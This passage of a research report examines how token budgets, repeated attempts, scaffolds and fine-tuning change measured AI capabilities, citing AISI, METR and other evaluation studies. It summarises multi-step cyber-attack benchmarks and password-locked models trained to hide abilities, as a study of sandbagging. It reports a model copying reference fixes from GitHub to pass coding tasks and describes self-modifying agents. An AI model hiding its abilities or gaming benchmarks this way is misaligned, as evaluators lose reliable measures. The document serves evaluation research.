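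A mid-2026 blog post on the same research, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which seems to contradict the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table. The difference comes from the starting budgets. AISI's figure is for a rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million, the most generous limits in published tests. TerminalBench's own time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and only the longest of them corresponds to 7.3 million tokens. Most of the improvement on software tasks therefore falls inside the range of budgets that testers already use. A tester at the top of that range misses almost nothing, and one at the bottom misses a lot. (AISI does not specify whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score.)

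The budget also affects comparisons between older and newer models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. This analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks and solved those tasks more reliably on five, but needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. If a new model's advantage lies partly in hard tasks that take many tokens, a small budget hides part of the progress.

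In its blog post, AISI concludes from this that newer models gain more from extra computation. The paper's figures clearly support this on three benchmarks (the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench) and weakly or not at all on the other three. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

### Longer cyber tasks and larger budgets

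In the March 2026 study with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of about $10 per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If that pattern continued, a tester who had gone from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would need a billion to get the same gain again. Some tests already use budgets that large. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

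AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models in mid-2026, it puts the 80% horizon on its capture-the-flag suite at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also makes progress look faster, since the trend in the horizon among models released over the preceding year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five months.

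AISI kept the 2.5 million cap on purpose. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, explains that the cap keeps results comparable over the years, and that without it models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. This makes the 14-hour figure much less certain than the 2-hour one. At the time, the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond all of them.

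Larger budgets lengthen the horizon because long tasks tend to use more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long AI systems can work on their own, and found the successful attempt at each that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget will therefore tend to cut off the longest tasks first.

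AISI's rule of thumb is steeper than this. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, but with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The rule can only be a loose illustration, and the relationship itself has many exceptions. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The data also include only tasks that some system solved, so they cannot show how many tokens the unsolved tasks would need.

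The Last Ones tests models on a single very long task, a 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to the theft of protected data. AISI estimates in its blog posts that a human expert would need 20 hours, while the research paper on the test, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), estimates 14. The paper reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million.

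None of those models finished the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model in AISI's mid-2026 analysis completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. But a large budget was not sufficient, since the earlier models also had 100 million tokens.

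The simulated network has no defenders, and nothing happens to a model that sets off an alarm. AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a better-secured network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

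### One long attempt or many short ones

A larger budget can pay for a longer attempt or for more attempts. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance, fifty give 92% and a hundred give more than 99%.

The formula applies to a single task, so a benchmark's average score is not enough to use it. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it solves each task half the time, and ten attempts per task would raise its score to 99.9%. On the second, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so more attempts would not raise its score.

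The formula also gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right. If nobody can tell which one, an attempt picked at random is right with probability *p*, however many attempts there are. An attacker can usually see at once whether an exploit worked, and so gets the full 40% chance of success, but may not get many attempts if each failure alerts the defenders. A patient who asks a medical question ten times gets ten answers and no sign of which one to trust. Taking the most common answer helps if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

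McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and about 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these last three benchmarks, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, because shorter attempts ended before the model had made enough progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

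The HealthBench gain is probably too high because it relies on the best of ten scores, and random grading errors raise a maximum. For this comparison, the team converted HealthBench's continuous scores into passes and fails, with the threshold at 0.38. When they checked the grading model against two stronger ones, they found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, about as often too high as too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, but they do so only in an average. If an answer deserves 0.2, normally distributed errors of that size would lift it over the threshold about 23% of the time. If the errors were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time. The errors tended to fall on the same questions, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Grading errors cannot explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only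 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

The best way to divide a computation budget depends on how long a model keeps making progress within one attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four AI agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Each solution gets a numerical score, so the agent can tell which of its attempts is best. The paper rates the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

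Independent attempts provide a baseline on this scale. If someone makes *n* + *m* attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the *n* beats the best of the *m* with odds of *n* to *m*. That is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*) points, so making ten times as many attempts always gains 400 points. Early in a session, many of the agents improved faster than this baseline, but all eventually improved more slowly.

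On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell behind the baseline after about 38 million tokens. Three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. These margins correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. A tester who gives a model 100 million tokens in a single attempt may therefore not see the best it can do with them. Liu and colleagues also found that leading human contestants in long programming contests kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off.

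### Telling a model whether it is right

Some of the gain from larger budgets comes from telling the model whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Letting a model submit more than once added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A model that learns its answer was wrong can try another, so part of the gain comes from the test ruling out wrong answers. The team left out multiple-choice questions because a model could have worked through the options.

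On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback does not explain the gain. A model can run code to check its own work on that benchmark, as it can on the two software benchmarks.

Even the attempts without feedback were scored generously, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, but it did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting any correct submission overstates how well a model performs for a user when it must settle on one answer and nobody else can check it.

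Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested the stricter case, in which the system has to choose what to submit. They gave five low-cost models 350 tasks and compared a single answer with methods that allowed two or four times the budget. If *O* is the event that at least one candidate answer is right and *S* the event that the submitted answer is right, then

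*P*(*S*) = *P*(*O*) × *P*(*S* | *O*).

More computation tends to raise the chance that a model produces at least one right answer, but a poor method of choosing among its answers can lose more than this gains. On the programming tasks, each of the five models wrote three candidate programs for each of 100 problems, and in 457 of the 500 cases at least one program was right. When the same model then had to choose among its candidates, it submitted a right program in only 376 cases, which was 8.6 percentage points worse than answering once. Most of this loss came from cases where the model returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, and choosing by the example tests supplied with each problem raised it to 453, both better than answering once.

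Letting a model write three answers and choose one raised mathematics scores by 4.0 points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems but submitted it for only 30. On tasks that involve acting in apps or on a command line, none of the methods improved the average score. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps, its successes on the app tasks fell from 78 to 55 out of 160.

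These results do not refute AISI's, because the models were weaker, the budgets were much smaller, and some of the losses on app tasks came from technical failures in the procedure. Such failures affected 159 of MiniMax M2.5's 160 app tasks. But the results do show that a larger budget can lower the score in a particular configuration, even though the best score over all configurations cannot fall when a larger budget becomes available.

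### Tokens spent without progress

A model that often runs out of tokens will not necessarily do better with a larger budget, as *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found. In this exercise by members of NAAIMES, testers ran two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode CTF, two sets of hacking challenges. On Cybench, Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but when the testers doubled the limit to 5 million, the success rate hardly changed. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model E kept working without getting closer to a solution, while Model F usually gave up long before the limit.

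Repeated attempts looked more promising than longer ones, which gained Models E and F almost nothing. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so on 57%. Given several tries, both models could therefore have solved more tasks at least once than their average scores suggest.

The exercise and AISI's experiments probably led to different conclusions because they tested different models. Model E solved only about one in ten Cybench attempts. AISI reports that extra budget rarely changed results on cyber tasks until November 2025, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A tester could have correctly concluded in 2025 that 2.5 million tokens were enough, but this would have been wrong for the models of 2026. The benefit of extra budget may also not extend to other kinds of task. AISI mentions METR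 results suggesting that very large budgets do not help with some software tasks.

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau in these experiments, with all six models' scores levelling off within the typical 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues also consider that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the grader may not distinguish good answers from better ones, or that the scaffold may not suit the task. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it used a single scaffold, which gave the models no tools on HealthBench. If a model does not know that two drugs interact and cannot look it up, more tokens are unlikely to help.

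## Experiments that vary the scaffold and the tools

A scaffold has many parts, unlike a token budget, which is a single number. A tester who swaps one scaffold for another usually changes most of those parts at once. Several teams have run the same models in different scaffolds since 2024, and the differences they found range from undetectable to 48 percentage points.

### Small gains over a competent baseline

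In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much scaffold work improves a finished model's performance. METR collected 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a misconfigured machine and answering questions that require web browsing. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had stopped rising.

METR's simplest scaffold gave the model only a command line and Python. With this scaffold, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the post-trained version released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6). METR then improved the scaffold for the June version by adopting OpenAI's format for calling tools and adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among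 them. The score rose to 38% (±6).

This last 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, so the effect may still be substantial. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much to a model whose developer has already trained it competently to act as an agent, but it had tried only some of the known techniques and did not have full access to the weights. The 25-point gain from post-training is probably an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model.

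A new scaffold can also lower performance. METR ran the same GPT-4 in two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold.

By 2026, developers were putting far more work into their own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating time horizons by using its general-purpose scaffolds instead. In February 2026, METR reported a direct comparison. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, several rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

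To judge the differences, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. Too few tokens does not seem to explain the result for Opus 4.5, because its horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million.

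The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex did worse because they ran without a user. Both products are mostly used by people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further changes, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a poor plan to the end and submitted the result instead of trying another approach.

METR compared each product with the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model, which made the baseline demanding. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR also tested the general GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. The author doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a developer close to a capability threshold.

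### Differences of up to 48 points

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. In one of their main examples, Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard scaffold for all models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 points is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and has a commercial interest in showing that such tools matter.

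*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest differences. The project ran 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. The team compared two scaffolds on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. One, SWE-Agent, has an interface designed for editing code. The other, a "generalist" scaffold, has the same set-up for every benchmark and offers web search, a command line, Python and a file editor.

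| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 54% | 24% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning effort | 54% | 46% | 8 |
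| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

Tested only with SWE-Agent, o4-mini at low effort and Opus 4.1 would have seemed equally capable. With the generalist scaffold, o4-mini would have seemed almost unable to do the work and Opus 4.1 fairly good at it.

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their evaluations, so small differences in the table mean little. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a 54% score is about 7 points. The 8-point difference for Opus 4.1 at high effort could therefore be due to chance, but the 48-point difference for o4-mini at low effort is about six times its standard error, which is too large for chance to explain.

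### Why the results differ so much

METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, but the generalist scaffold hardly worked at all for several models. In the generalist scaffold, o3 cost $586, more than any other model, and solved nothing. That looks more like an incompatibility between the model and the scaffold than a mild lack of suitable tools. Kapoor and colleagues describe how such failures arise. For example, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it withdrew a setting that many scaffolds relied on. A scaffold can also hit a provider's rate limit and fail silently, so the tester records the failure as a wrong answer. The team repaired the faults it found, but readers cannot tell from the published scores whether another fault caused o3's zero.

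A large difference between two scaffolds may therefore mean that one is very good or that the other is very bad. A tester with an unsuitable scaffold can miss nearly all of a model's ability, as the 6% for o4-mini shows. But METR's comparison suggests that a tester with a competent scaffold may gain little by replacing it with a developer's product.

A purpose-built scaffold does not always beat a general one. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search and several steps of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort scored 64.2% in a generalist scaffold and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, which was built for web research. Claude Opus 4 without extra reasoning scored 30.3% in the generalist scaffold and 57.6% in Open Deep Research. The 30.3% may reflect a faulty run, because Opus 4 at high effort scored 64.8% in the same scaffold. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues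 found enough such reversals to conclude that designers have to match scaffolds to models.

The type of task also affects how much a scaffold or a tool can add. On SciCode, a benchmark of 65 scientific programming problems, o4-mini at low effort solved six problems for $1.74 when the scaffold only prompted it for the code. With a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search tool, it solved three for $46.30. A difference of three problems could easily be chance, but the tools brought no visible benefit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when developers cut its tools from 15 to two.

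Scaffolds also differ in how many tokens they need for similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, with a limit of 50 minutes per task and no cap on turns. One of them, Kimi K3, solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, using 2.6 million tokens per solved task, and 96.0% in Pi, using 1.3 million. With a tight token budget, Pi might have solved clearly more tasks than mini-swe-agent, so a ranking of scaffolds at one budget could reverse at another.

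Developers may also train a model to work in their own scaffold. OpenAI does this with retained reasoning and compaction, which is why those two settings mattered so much on ARC-AGI-3. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. This could explain why Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code than in SEAL. But on METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, which suggests that Claude Code doesn't give it a large general advantage. The advantage may be limited to changes in existing software projects, or SEAL may be a weaker baseline than ReAct. No experiment has separated these explanations.

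Some of the gain on SWE-bench Pro could also have come from looking up answers. The benchmark uses public software projects whose real fixes are available online. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model with open network access copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold that makes it easier to search the web could raise the score without making the system better at programming. It is unknown whether this affected the 55.4% for Opus 4.5.

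### Agreement on rankings

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how often a change of scaffold alters the conclusion a tester would draw. They analysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had grown to 54 models (with each reasoning effort counted separately) and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark, they estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the models:

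agreement = (*a* + *b*/*n*) / (*a* + *b*/*n* + *c* + *e*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are variances. The term *a* measures how much models differ in overall ability, *b* how much their strengths differ from task to task, *c* how much the benefit of a particular scaffold differs between models, and *e* the remaining variation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

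As *n* grows, the formula approaches *a*/(*a* + *c*). If models differ as much in how well a scaffold suits them as they do in ability, then *a* = *c*, and adding tasks alone cannot raise agreement above 0.5.

The estimates ran from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of published papers. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called SeeAct (42.3% to 36.7%) but lower in one called Browser-Use (32.0% to 40.0%).

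These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. A tester who wants to rank models would often do better to spend money on more scaffolds than on more tasks.

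Agreement on rankings can be falsely reassuring in a safety evaluation. If a new scaffold added 20 points to every model's score, the ranking would not change, but several models might cross a capability threshold. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement of the nine benchmarks, but Opus 4.1 scored 35.6% on it with the generalist scaffold and 51.1% with one built for the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

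They also found signs that scaffolds change which tasks a system solves even when its average score stays the same. In the pooled data, they estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. An attacker can use this by switching scaffolds after a failure. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model GLM-5.3 scored almost the same in mini-swe-agent and Pi, but it solved 15 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 21 only in Pi. Trying both would have solved 98.9% of the tasks, compared with 95.6% or 96.6% with one scaffold. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt, since each model tried each task once per scaffold.

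### What a share of variance can hide

SWE-Bench Pro V2 seems to provide the strongest evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 original tasks, leaving 642. They then tested the three models, blocking all network access except the connection to the model. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the number solved out of 51 especially hard tasks in brackets.

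| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 31.7%. About 65% was variation between individual attempts that none of these factors accounts for. Few people would conclude from the model's small share that the choice of model is unimportant, and the same caution applies to the scaffold.

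Both figures are small partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could hardly raise their scores. Inkling had more room to improve, and its score varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds. On the hard tasks, it solved 41% in Pi and 63% in OpenCode.

The measure also makes large effects look small, because it divides them by the variance of individual successes and failures. Suppose one scaffold solves 40% of the tasks and another solves 60%, with equal numbers of attempts. The overall success rate is 50%, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.1² = 0.01. The 20-point difference explains 4% of the variance. By the same calculation, the drop from 54% to 6% for o4-mini would explain only 27%.

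The relative size of the model and scaffold effects depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the tester includes. In Dan and colleagues' data, the model's share is about nine times the scaffold's, but most of it comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by 0.9 points on average, about as much as the three scaffolds' average scores differ with those two models.

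Zhang, Xu and colleagues restrict their thesis to "comparable frontier models", among which the choice of model has little effect almost by definition. Their comparison from Morph's leaderboard also uses only one model, run in two scaffolds. Their thesis may well hold for the companies at the top of a leaderboard, but they do not show that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

Their practical proposal does not depend on the thesis. They ask testers to publish the full scaffold with every score, including how it builds the context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. To compare models, they recommend either using one disclosed scaffold for all of them or testing every model in several scaffolds and reporting the effects of the model and the scaffold separately.

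### Scaffolds that do the model's work

A scaffold can also make a weak model look strong. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original set-up, the scaffold did all of this and also retried after errors. Models from two leading companies scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

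Separately, the grader gave invented records the same mark as correct ones, because it checked the format of a submission and the agent's own report of its work. To fix both faults, the team left the key decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had looked alike then scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to zero (two open-weight models) on a scale from 0 to 1. Either change alone left the models tied or misgraded. The two zeros are partly due to a mechanical burden, because the models now had to write out the whole set of records themselves.

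A safety evaluation should generally count whatever a scaffold contributes. But if a program completes a dangerous task without a language model, the result is evidence about the program and gives no reason to restrict the model. A tester can check for this by running the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model, as was done for the ComtradeBench leaderboard.

Scaffolds can also contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on tests with an official scaffold for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, before an automated review of the logs revealed that the scaffold's worked examples came from the benchmark itself. They discarded all the results.

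### Automatic improvement of scaffolds

In most of these experiments, people wrote the scaffolds. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little money and no outside help. They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and a budget of eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. Within that budget, they compared five methods:

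- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign its own workflow.

The agent's success rate on 36 hacking tasks rose from a baseline of 0.58 to above 0.81 in the best result. The baseline allowed only one attempt, while the best result allowed retries, so the higher rate applies only where an attacker can retry without being locked out.

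Other systems automate scaffold design more fully. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system keeps an archive of agents, selects some as parents and has them edit their own code to produce new versions. Because editing an agent is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. The agents do not control the process that selects parents and manages the archive.

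The name refers to a theoretical design from 2003 by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system relies on tests instead of proof, according to a review of this research in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, since an agent with an ordinary score may still lead to good successors. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

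Automatic changes to the scaffold can help even a strong model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a system called AHE that raised GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by evolving the scaffold. This gain of 7.3 points is close to the 8 points METR got from its own scaffold work in 2024, though METR used a different benchmark and a much less capable model.

Self-modifying systems also make disclosure harder. A tester can publish a fixed scaffold so that others can repeat the test. Live-SWE-Agent may finish a task with tools it created during that task, so a tester would also have to record the changes it made.

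## Experiments with further training: what fine-tuning adds or brings out

Unlike a new scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In the s1 paper (early 2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model on about a thousand worked examples, after which it reasoned at length before answering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites this work as evidence that a little fine-tuning can raise a model's abilities well above those advertised, and adds that researchers still poorly understand such untapped abilities in open-weight models.

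The size of the gain probably depends on what the model has already learned. When OpenAI tried similar training in August 2025 on a model that already had extensive reasoning training, the model's scores on hacking tasks barely changed.

### Why a thousand examples can be enough

A thousand examples contain very little text compared with a model's pre-training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its two open-weight models were trained on trillions of tokens. A thousand worked examples of 5,000 tokens each would add less than one part in 200,000. That is too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the mathematics must already be in the weights. The examples can, however, teach a habit, such as writing out each step and checking it before going on, that lets the model use the mathematics it has already learned.

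*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier account by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay much as they were. This would explain why a little training can appear to remove a skill and a little more can bring it back.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, informally define a latent skill. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill, would make the model exhibit it. A model that translates French words when told to act as a professional translator possesses the skill, but one that needs a French dictionary in the prompt does not. The definition covers only skills that prompts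 can bring out, so it excludes a skill that appears only after training on fifty examples.

When a score jumps after fine-tuning, a tester can look for signs that the skill was already there. If very few examples were enough, the examples probably did not teach the skill. If training on algebra also raises the score in geometry, the examples cannot have taught the geometry. The best evidence comes from a control, a second model pre-trained without the relevant material. If the first model reaches a given score after fifty examples and the control needs fifty thousand, the first model almost certainly already had the skill in some form. Building such a control for a frontier model would mean paying for pre-training twice, so the closest experiments use much smaller models.

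### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers normally cannot tell how much of a model's ability they have found. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. If *x* is a task and *y* an answer, the training data were

*D* = {(*x*, *y*) : *y* from the weak model} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, *y*) : *y* from the strong model}.

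The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Let *l* be the locked model's score, *u* its score with the password and *a* its score after elicitation. The share of the hidden ability that the method recovered is

*r* = (*a* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, the lock hides 50 percentage points of performance. Fine-tuning that raises the score to 50% without the password has recovered 40 of those points, or 80%.

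The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining flaws in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks that call for long answers, training on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject often unlocked subjects locked with a different password.

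The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below its own score with the password. Adding more of these examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned it on examples from an earlier Claude. If a model is more able than anyone who can write examples for it, this kind of fine-tuning may not reveal its full ability.

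A tester without good examples can still use reinforcement learning if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of its best answers, and the cycle repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few right answers to reward. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 640 has a 47% chance of containing at least one success.

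Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material. They compared three ways of recovering the ability:

- prompting, for instance by showing the model solved examples or writing the start of its answer
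- activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs
- fine-tuning.

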